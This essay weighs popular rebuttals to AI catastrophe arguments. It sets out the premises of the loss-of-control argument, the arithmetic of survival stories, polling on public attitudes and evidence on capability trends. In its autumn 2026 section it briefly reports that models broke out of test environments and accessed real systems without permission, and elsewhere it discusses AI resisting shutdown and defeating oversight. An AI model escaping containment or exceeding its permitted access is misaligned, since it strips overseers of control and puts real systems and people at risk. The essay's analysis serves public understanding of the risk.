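# Common public rebuttals to AI catastrophe arguments, assessed on their merits

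## What AI catastrophe arguments claim and how a rebuttal is tested

AI catastrophe arguments claim that advanced artificial intelligence could kill a large part of humanity or permanently end humanity's control over its future. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is an influential source of such arguments, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought them to a much wider public. Many people respond with a short rebuttal, such as "someone can pull the plug" or "it's all hype". A rebuttal is any reason for rejecting a catastrophe argument or for not acting on it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) observes that the media sometimes cover such criticism extensively, while academics have given it much less attention. That may be why the rebuttals mostly circulate as one-liners, without their premises.

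Developers train an AI model by using software to adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on example data. Anyone with the file of weights and suitable hardware can then run the model, which is called inference. Training a leading model takes far more hardware than running one copy of it, so a limit on training need not limit inference. An agent is an AI system that takes many steps on its own, using software tools, to complete a task. For example, a model works as an agent when it is left alone for some hours to find and repair a fault in a company's software, but not when it answers a single question as a chatbot.

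### The loss-of-control argument

The argument at the centre of most of the research concerns loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. It has four premises:

1. AI systems become capable enough to threaten humanity.
2. Some of these systems pursue goals that conflict with human goals.
3. Such a system can gain the means to act on its goals.
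4. People fail to stop it.

Premise 1 does not require a machine far smarter than any person. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out in *AI Survival Stories* (2025) that millions of systems of roughly human ability might be enough if they were in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy.

Premise 2 concerns misaligned systems, which pursue goals that differ from those their developers or users intended. A system can be misaligned without hating people. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a version of the argument that later authors often start from, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets out the steps of that argument in a table. Carlsmith's premise about misalignment is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be harder to build than systems that do. This is much weaker than "AI will be hostile",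 so a rebuttal of the stronger claim may not address it.

Premise 3 covers money, computers, access to machinery and people willing to help, which are useful for almost any goal. Premise 4 covers the off switch. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) separates the claim that AI agents are likely to pursue human disempowerment from the claim that agents which do so will resist shutdown. The second claim is a reply to the objection that people could simply switch such systems off. It does not support the first, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

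The argument gets shorter when people make it in speech. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning. In 14 chains from 12 speakers, the argument goes directly from vastly capable systems with the wrong goals to extinction or catastrophic harm. The only explanation for why nobody stops these systems is that they are "sufficiently capable". In six further chains, four speakers fill this gap by arguing that a much more intelligent entity can predict and exploit less intelligent ones. A listener who answers "just turn it off" may therefore be fairly asking for a step that the speaker skipped.

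The argument is mostly about systems that do not exist yet. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that current systems did not pose an immediate risk of loss of control, and that decisions made now would affect whether later systems do.

Some catastrophe arguments describe a slower loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both AI systems undermining control measures and people passively ceding control as loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and argues that disruption alone can make people lose control, even if no AI gains it. These versions depend much less on premise 2, so arguing that machines will never want anything does little to rebut them.

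### Misuse and unemployment

Two other arguments are often confused with this one. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They class loss of control as a malfunction and labour market effects as a systemic risk, and it is worth keeping the two separate.

Catastrophe through misuse requires a person who wants to do great harm and an AI system able to help, for instance with a biological weapon. The rebuttal "It only does what people tell it to" is relevant to the loss-of-control argument, but it doesn't answer the misuse argument, because a perfectly obedient system would help such a person. The concern also applies to existing systems. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices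 develop such weapons.

AI could cause mass unemployment without a malicious person or a misaligned machine. This could ruin many lives without killing a large part of humanity or ending human control. Whether it happens depends on economic questions, above all whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people. Showing that most jobs are safe therefore doesn't address premises 2 to 4. Job loss is still relevant to catastrophe in one way, because AI becomes harder to withdraw as it takes over more work.

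### What a rebuttal has to deny

A rebuttal can deny one of the premises, accept them but deny that catastrophe follows, or accept that there is some risk but deny that it calls for action now.

Denying that the conclusion follows is the least common of these replies in conversation, but philosophers have developed it carefully. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment* (2025), compares AI systems with nation-states. States have long-term goals, favour some people over others and come into conflict all the time, yet nobody infers from this alone that they will destroy humanity. Svarc argues that getting from conflict to destruction requires the further premise that, for a wide range of goals, an AI's best way to get everything it wants would be to seek power, even if that meant destroying humanity. An AI might want some power but also want to avoid violence or defer to people. Cappelen, Goldstein and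 Hawthorne, in their *Responses to Critics* (2025), are sympathetic to the general point but answer that states keep the peace partly by deterrence, which needs opponents of comparable strength. The rebuttal therefore depends a good deal on how large the gap in power between AI systems and humans becomes, which the comparison with states can't settle.

Whether a rebuttal shows that no action is needed depends on which claim it refutes. Public debate often confuses the claim that a catastrophe will happen with the claim that it is probable enough to act on, and refuting the first can leave the second intact. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) makes this point about an objection from moral realism, roughly the hope that a very intelligent machine would discover what is right and act on it. The paper concludes that the argument for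 risk stands, since this possibility lowers the probability of catastrophe but not to zero. That conclusion is a little too quick, because almost any disaster has a probability above zero, and a rebuttal succeeds in practice if it shows that the probability is too low to act on.

How low is low enough depends on what is at stake. Suppose a precaution costs C, the catastrophe would cost L, the catastrophe has probability p, and the precaution removes a fraction r of that probability. On a simple expected-value reckoning the precaution is worth taking when

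p × r × L > C.

If a precaution costs a ten-thousandth of what the catastrophe would cost and removes a tenth of the risk, it is worth taking once the probability p exceeds one in a thousand. Above that threshold, "It probably won't happen" can be true without being a reason to reject the precaution. The formula also allows a reasonable rebuttal that people seldom make. If nothing anyone could do today would reduce the risk, r is zero, and even a high p gives no reason to take the precaution.

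*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that larger stakes lower the probability needed to justify action, using the space shuttle *Challenger* as its example. The engineers who warned against the 1986 launch had no large statistical trials to support them, but managers still had to decide. The obvious objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can demand anything by describing a big enough disaster. The paper replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Researchers' estimates only partly support this. The 1,321 answers that *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) uses for comparison have a median of 5%, but they range from 0% to 70% even without the most extreme tenth. Estimates that far apart show that researchers disagree and can't be treated as a measurement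 of the risk.

Vredenburgh describes a subtler problem with "not yet" in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025). Under the precautionary principle, decision-makers should avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. If they evaluate one more model, slightly better than the last, they will find hardly any added risk and a clear benefit, but if they evaluate the whole series of models, they may well conclude that development should stop. The principle doesn't specify which to evaluate, so two people can accept it and agree on the facts but still disagree about acting now. Cappelen and colleagues reply that each year's development makes the next year's harder to undo, and that an honest assessment of a single year should include this.

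### Survival stories and the arithmetic of barriers

Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories", or ways humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years. In a technical plateau, AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity because the science is too hard. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In the alignment story, extremely powerful systems exist but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. In the oversight story, some systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them. Premise 1 is false in both plateau stories, premise 2 in the alignment story and premise 4 in the oversight story.

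The method is useful because it makes optimists explain why they expect humanity to survive. Anyone who expects survival, even on the grounds that "doom is speculative", is relying on one or more of these stories, and each has its own difficulties. The stories work like barriers in what safety engineers call a Swiss cheese model, where every slice has holes and an accident gets through only where the holes line up. The chance of destruction is estimated by multiplying the four probabilities of failure, each assuming that the earlier barriers have already failed. Cappelen and colleagues work through several imaginary characters, whose confidence in each story is as follows.

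| Character | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each of the four barriers is nine times more likely to fail than the strong optimist does, so the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times as high. The paper considers the strong optimist unreasonable and puts the risk at 5% or more. Its simplest argument for this grants an 80% chance that one of the plateaus holds, which leaves a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk under 5%, someone would then have to be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight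 will work.

The strong optimist's figure resembles a common thought, that with so many safeguards, one of them will surely hold. Four barriers that each fail independently 10% of the time all fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or one in 10,000. If there is also a 20% chance of a single cause that defeats all four at once, the total becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0001, or about 20%. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so making each barrier ten times better against independent failures would not visibly change the total.

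A shared cause can make joint failure much more likely even when each barrier's own failure rate stays the same. If each barrier still fails 10% of the time, but half of that comes from a shared cause with a probability of 5%, all four fail together slightly more than 5% of the time. That is about five hundred times the rate for independent barriers. An inspector who examined the barriers one by one would find the same 10% failure rate in both cases.

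The formula is still valid because it uses the rate at which each barrier fails *given* that the earlier ones have failed. The mistake is using stand-alone rates instead. In the example with the 20% common cause, the first barrier fails 28% of the time. If every earlier barrier has failed, the second fails 74% of the time, the third 97% and the fourth more than 99%.

Whether AI has such a common cause is an empirical question, and the 20% is only an illustration, but candidates are easy to find. For example, Cappelen and colleagues concede that their difficulties for alignment and for oversight overlap, because a system in strategic conflict with humanity is also harder to control. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) argues that the relations between the layers make destruction more probable than a first guess from ignorance would suggest. Grossi adds that uncertainty about the state space,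 the list of ways the world could turn out, affects any such estimate.

Dung's *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* (2025) also objects mainly to an incomplete list, in this case the list of survival stories. It adds a possible story in which many superhuman systems exist, some of them misaligned, but none can take over because the others would stop it. Humanity then survives without a plateau and without human oversight in any normal sense. This story denies premise 3, which none of the original four stories does. Omitting a survival story makes the estimate of doom too high, whereas omitting a story of destruction makes it too low in the traditional approach. Dung therefore treats the survival-story method as giving an upper bound and the traditional approach as giving a lower bound, and recommends using both. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, at least one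 estimate is wrong.

Cappelen and colleagues accept multipolar survival as a fifth story and accept in principle that their estimate is an upper bound, but they doubt that it is much too high. They argue that someone guessing whether a friend will come to a party can list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter as reasons for absence, and will rarely go far wrong by leaving out unknown reasons. This comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is, because people have seen many friends miss parties but have never seen a civilisation build machines more capable than itself.

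Vredenburgh raises a harder objection to answer by questioning whether one working barrier is enough. Drawing on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Vredenburgh distinguishes decisive risks, such as somebody starting a nuclear war, from accumulative ones, such as a financial crisis that builds up as connected banks lose their resilience. If harm from AI accumulates in this way across armies, markets and governments, a technical plateau might still leave the world fragile and full of moderately capable systems. Cappelen and colleagues reply that systems able to cause extinction slowly would already be powerful enough that, by definition, no plateau had occurred. This definition keeps the model consistent, but it makes a plateau much harder to reach than the everyday idea that progress will level off. They also define survival broadly enough to include a future in which AI systems hold political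 control but leave people free in their personal lives. That future is a catastrophe if permanent loss of control counts as one.

### Four questions for every rebuttal

Four questions bring out what a rebuttal establishes and what it leaves open:

1. Which premise does it deny, or does it deny the inference or the need to act?
2. What in it is established fact?
3. What does it assume without saying so?
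4. What observation would count for or against it?

The third question is whether the rebuttal needs unstated premises to reach its conclusion. Catastrophe arguments also have such premises, as Svarc's missing premise shows, and Dung is right that neither side should be treated as the default.

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) is a good model for the fourth question. It lists gaps in the argument and describes what the world might look like if each gap matters. One gap is that useful AI systems may never pursue any goal single-mindedly. People can check this by looking for systems that make films or try to make Walmart profitable, with plans and business forecasts, but have no perceptible interest in controlling anything beyond the job.

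*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and autonomous replication in systems available up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to carry over to real use, and researchers may never be able to responsibly run a test that would for the most dangerous properties. Such weak evidence gives little support to either alarm or the rebuttal that "they tested it and found nothing".

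Another rebuttal is that governments would ban the technology before it became that dangerous. This denies premise 1, by way of the cultural plateau. International agreements already ban chemical weapons, and strong taboos surround human cloning. But the rebuttal tacitly assumes that countries would agree on the danger, that someone could draw a clear line between permitted and forbidden research, and that the ban would last although every party to it could gain by cheating. Historical support is modest at best. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in some field, though New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They think an accident is the most likely route to a ban. If a serious accident led to an agreement that the leading AI powers kept even when it hurt their own interests, that would count strongly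 for this rebuttal. It would count against the rebuttal if development carried on as before after such an accident.

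## Which rebuttals people give, and how often

The best evidence on what people say against AI risk is *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a 2023 study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The statement, a single sentence from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), says that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such ...". Hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed it. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. For the new study, the organisation asked 1,101 other Americans, recruited online, whether they agreed and why, then grouped the explanations from the 342 who disagreed into themes. One explanation could count under several themes.

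### Reasons in people's own words

The most common theme, in 36% of these explanations, was that other problems deserve priority. In 23.4%, people said AI would not cause extinction, mostly without giving a reason, and in 21.6% they said it was not a threat yet. Human control over AI and the benefits of AI each came up in 8.8%. In 5%, people thought AI was incapable of such harm, typically because it has no consciousness or emotions, and 2.9% dismissed the fear as science fiction. Two people (0.6%) objected that AI has no physical body.

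About half of the explanations (36 + 21.6 − 7.9 = 49.7%) included "other priorities" or "not yet", and 7.9% included both. A person can give either reason and still think that AI may one day destroy humanity. Catastrophe arguments are mostly meant to show that the danger is real, which doesn't address the objection of someone who expects climate change to cause extinction first.

The researchers counted "someone can pull the plug" under the theme of control, not as a separate theme. One respondent, who admitted to not fully understanding AI, asked why nobody could just shut off the computer running it. About 30 people, less than 3% of those surveyed, mentioned control in any form. But respondents had read only a one-sentence statement that didn't explain how an AI would destroy anyone. People probably bring up the off switch more often in conversation than in this survey, because it is a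 natural reply to someone who has just described a machine taking over.

Some of the shares are probably too low, because the researchers counted only what people explicitly wrote. "AI is nothing to worry about" would not have counted as a denial of extinction, although presumably nobody who writes it expects AI to cause extinction. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not know the real reasons for their opinions and may make up plausible ones when surveyed, so someone who named climate change as a reason might still disagree after hearing a good answer to it.

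### How the wording may have shaped the answers

The statement's wording leads people to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and many of those who disagreed did so. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Rethink Priorities points out that people can read "alongside" to mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, that it belongs in roughly the same class, or only that it should be somewhere on the list. Those who took it in the first sense could reject the statement and still support strong measures against AI risk, so the 36% partly reflects how people reacted to the comparison.

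The wording can't explain all of it, because many people brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Concern about climate change may also be why the theme was more common among younger respondents (43.3%) than older ones (27.8%). Rethink Priorities found this age difference without a prior hypothesis, and it needs confirming in a larger sample. If it is real, the overall figure is probably too high for the country as a whole, because half of the people who disagreed were 30 or younger, making them a much younger group than American adults in general, and the researchers did not weight the results to correct for this.

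An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing half of the respondents the same sentence without the mention of pandemics and nuclear war. Comparing existing surveys is a poor substitute, because agreement varies widely between groups even when the wording is the same. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of American voters agreed with the statement in a July 2023 poll, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024.

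The newer open-ended surveys cover people's worries, not their reasons for disagreeing. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that the team asked what worried people most about AI and sorted the answers by hand. The article's full title includes the answer "Our survey suggests not". That is a strong conclusion to draw from a question about people's greatest worry, since the results would not show that a researcher ranked extinction second.

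Some experts may be unconcerned partly because they have had little exposure to the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about the central ideas of AI safety also worried least about catastrophe. Knowledge may make people worry, but worried people are also more likely to read about the subject, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

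### Opinion in autumn 2026

The public has now heard a good deal more about the danger that these rebuttals address. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, announced on X that he was resigning. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that could improve itself and surpass people. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon did not call the companies' safety work fake, but thought it was inadequate given the competitive pressure and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

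Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for giving superintelligent systems the intended goals. His estimate is one person's judgement, about twice the median of the researchers' estimates mentioned earlier, but it made news because he leads this research.

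Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). They followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and accessed real computer systems without permission. Coxon denied that the warning was a "marketing stunt". In a poll for Politico a week later, 26% of Americans thought that AI leaders who give such warnings are marketing their products, while about half thought they mean it, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

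In the same poll, 17% called it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on a September poll. But when Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting autonomously.

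Views of AI risk also differ by party. In an Economist/YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans. The political gap in concern about extinction seems to be new. In 2023, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. The share has since risen to 61% among liberals but has hardly changed among conservatives, at 44%. The mix of rebuttals may well have changed along with these views, so the 2023 shares for each rebuttal are only a rough guide to what people would say today.

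Polls give little evidence that the September debate suddenly changed people's minds. Early in 2026 YouGov found 41% of Americans concerned that a technology would end the human race, far below Quinnipiac's 73%, but the two polls asked different questions. YouGov asked about technology in general and whether it *will* end the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could potentially* threaten survival, which is much easier to say yes to. Answers changed much less when pollsters repeated a question word for word. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that the share who think AI is having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, in a poll with a margin of error of three points. Quinnipiac found little change since March in whether people expect AI to do them more harm than good in daily life.

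Support for slowing AI development is broad. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called slower development a good thing and 13% called it a bad one. By October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). How far people want to go depends on the options pollsters offer. In the Politico poll, 48% preferred a pause and 31% preferred continued development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted to slow down.

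The rebuttal that AI will not reduce the number of jobs has little public support. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in June how AI would affect the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Seventy-one percent expected fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024, while 10% expected little difference and 5% expected more.

### What the polls measure

People's concern about extinction doesn't show how likely they think it is, since someone who puts the chance at 2% can be more concerned than someone who puts it at 20%. The 25% in the Quinnipiac poll who were not concerned may have held any of the rebuttals, or none. They might think that AI will never be capable enough, that people will keep control, or that there is no point in worrying. Polls of the public also can't show whether a rebuttal is correct.

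Concern about AI also doesn't usually make it a priority for voters. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June. In it, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Among the voters who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten left AI off their list. The title's "don't care" is unfair to them, since a voter who can pick only two issues may choose the cost of living and still care about others.

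The form of the question matters just as much when people compare dangers. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans picked up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. YouGov reports that few people across several Western countries chose robots or AI. Rethink Priorities notes that even fewer think of AI when answering an open question, without a list, about the causes of extinction by 2100.

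| What people said about AI | Who | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that it could threaten human survival | US adults, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that it could destroy humanity | US adults, September 2026 | 63% |
| Likely to make humanity extinct | US voters, May–June 2026 | 27% |
| Among the three likeliest causes of extinction, from a list | Several Western countries | 9–16% |
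| A possible cause of extinction, named without a list | US respondents | about 7% |
| One of the two top issues | US voters, May–June 2026 | 6% |

The polls differ in date and population, and some of the lower figures predate the September debate. But timing can't explain the gap between the 27% and the 6%, because both came from the same voters in the same week. The low figures fit the 2023 answers quite well. Many people accept that AI might be dangerous but rank it below other concerns.

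### Lists of arguments and objections

Researchers have also collected arguments on both sides, without counting how many people hold them. AI Impacts, a research group, lists ten arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence, each with counterarguments. One argument is that humans dominate other animals because they are cleverer, so a cleverer "species" of machines would dominate humans. A counterargument is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not obviously dominated them.

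AI Impacts also showed arguments for AI risk to about 500 Americans. The results were confusing and are weak evidence about which arguments persuade the public. Even deciding what to ask is difficult. When readers of the list discussed how to vote on it, one thought the question was how much an argument had changed their estimate of the risk, but the person asking meant what their estimate would be if they had seen only that argument. Someone who already put the risk at 50% could answer "0" to one version and "50" to the other without any change of opinion.

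For objections, the most systematic catalogue is *AI Risk Skepticism* by Vemir Ambartsoumean and Roman Yampolskiy. PauseAI's *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks*, a summary by a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, sorts its contents into six families:

- there will be a long time to prepare;
- AI cannot have human-like abilities;
- AI cannot have goals or autonomy;
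- AI will not gain uncontrolled power;
- AI will come to share human values;
- regulation will prevent the risks.

The most common public answer, that other problems matter more, is missing from the summary. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, comes closer to it in his 2024 blog post *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He groups the objections by what the objector believes, such as "human-level AI is impossible", "AI will be kind" and "companies will build only safe systems". He also describes people asking him to stop talking about catastrophe because it draws attention away from AI's existing harms to human rights. Their objection is about which problems with AI to discuss, whereas most of the public's answers weigh AI against war, disease and the climate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*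 discusses the worry about distraction at more length.

Both catalogues come from people who think the risk is serious, and their standard of proof reflects this. Bengio wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about, so an objection that only shows catastrophe to be less likely fails his test, even though it could matter a great deal to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention. Choosing which objections to answer is another source of bias. One reader of AI Impacts' list complained that its counterarguments were consistently bad, as if the group had not been talking to good critics.

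The table below lists the rebuttals from the survey and the catalogues, and several others common in public debate. It matches them to the four premises of the loss-of-control argument: (1) AI becomes capable enough, (2) its goals conflict with human goals, (3) it gains the means to act on its goals, and (4) people fail to stop it.

| Rebuttal | What it denies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
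| AI is overhyped | Premise 1 | How capable later systems will be |
| It is only a program, with no wishes | Premise 2 | Misuse by people |
| AI will be kind, or will share human values | Premise 2 | What happens if one system is an exception |
| It has no body | Premise 3 | Harm through computers, money and human helpers |
| Computing power is too centralised for an AI to escape | Premise 3, and premise 4 if centralisation makes a system easier to stop | Harm by a system that stays where it is |
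| Someone can pull the plug | Premise 4 | Whether anyone would notice and decide in time |
| An AI would not resist being switched off | Premise 4 | Whether people would want to switch it off |
| Regulation will prevent the risks | Premise 4, or premise 1 if governments ban the research | Whether the rules come in time and everyone obeys them |
| AI will not cause extinction | The conclusion, without saying which premise is false | Permanent loss of control that leaves people alive |
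| The warnings are marketing | No premise; it gives a reason to distrust the speaker | All four premises |
| People have always predicted doom | No premise; it gives a reason to distrust such predictions | All four premises |
| Jobs will not vanish | No premise; it answers the separate argument about unemployment | All four premises |
| AI is not a threat yet | Premise 1 for present systems, and the need to act now | How long preparation would take |
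| Other dangers are more urgent | The need to act now | Whether the danger is real |
| The benefits are too great to give up | The need to act, if acting means losing the benefits | Precautions that would keep most of the benefits |

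## "AI is overhyped"

People who call AI overhyped may mean that today's systems do less than advertised, that progress will soon stall, or that good test scores don't carry over to real work. These are separate claims, and the strength of the evidence for them varies. Only a lasting stall would make premise 1 of the loss-of-control argument false, because that premise is about what AI systems will become able to do. The other two claims affect how soon the premise might come true and how much anyone can learn from benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Companies that sell AI have a commercial motive to exaggerate, but outsiders can check much of what the systems do.

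### What today's systems get wrong

Leading models often guess when they can't answer a question reliably. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of a model's failed questions that it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two strongest public models. A few weeks earlier, the firm had found 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but only 11% and 4% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

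The hallucination rate is easy to misread. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly, and gives wrong answers to the rest instead of declining, has a rate of 100% even though it is wrong only 10% of the time. The differences between companies also suggest that developers have a lot of influence over how often models guess, so guessing is poor evidence of a permanent limit.

AI is similarly capable but unreliable at programming. In October 2026 the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades an AI's code changes by whether the software's maintainers would accept them, a stricter standard than whether the code runs. The best score in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is 49.1%, for Fable 5.2. Maintainers would therefore reject about half of the best model's work, which people can fairly cite against the claim that AI can replace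 programmers.

Models are weaker still at judging research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for random guessing. With so few pairs, the standard error is about five percentage points, so the model's score is hard to distinguish from guessing, but its gap from the human score is harder to attribute to chance. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models. Despite a year of rapid improvement in other areas, they did no better than chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

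Sceptics often cite a trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. This gap between belief and measurement is probably the most lasting result, because so many claims about AI's usefulness come from users' impressions.

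The slowdown seems not to have lasted. In a follow-up published in February 2026, METR estimated that developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error ran from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was only 4% less. METR warned that these figures were unreliable because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the estimates understate how much time it saves.

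A newer pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covers a single task and can't show how either group compares with people who have no AI. It does suggest that results from the tools of early 2025 are weak evidence about those of late 2026.

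### Whether progress is about to stall

The general measures of AI progress were all still rising in November 2026. One of them is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this gain equals roughly four months' progress at that rate. The scale has no natural unit, and the gap between two scores depends on the statistical model behind the index, so the index is better evidence that models are improving than of whether the improvement is speeding up.

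METR's "time horizon" has a more intuitive unit. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR (2026) explained in a note on the measure's limitations that it doesn't show how long an AI can work on its own. Models usually finish much faster than people do. The figures are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

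OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That rate is consistent with the rise from 2 hours 17 minutes to 40 hours in 15 months, which takes slightly more than four doublings, or one about every three and a half months. This is only a rough check because METR changed the tasks in between.

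There are good technical objections to the trend. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's score considerably. Many of these tasks were in cybersecurity and machine learning, areas in which companies were deliberately training their models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model that moves from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that moves from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. This makes some of the early progress less impressive, but GPT-5's horizon was already past that range, so the finding doesn't account for the growth since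 then.

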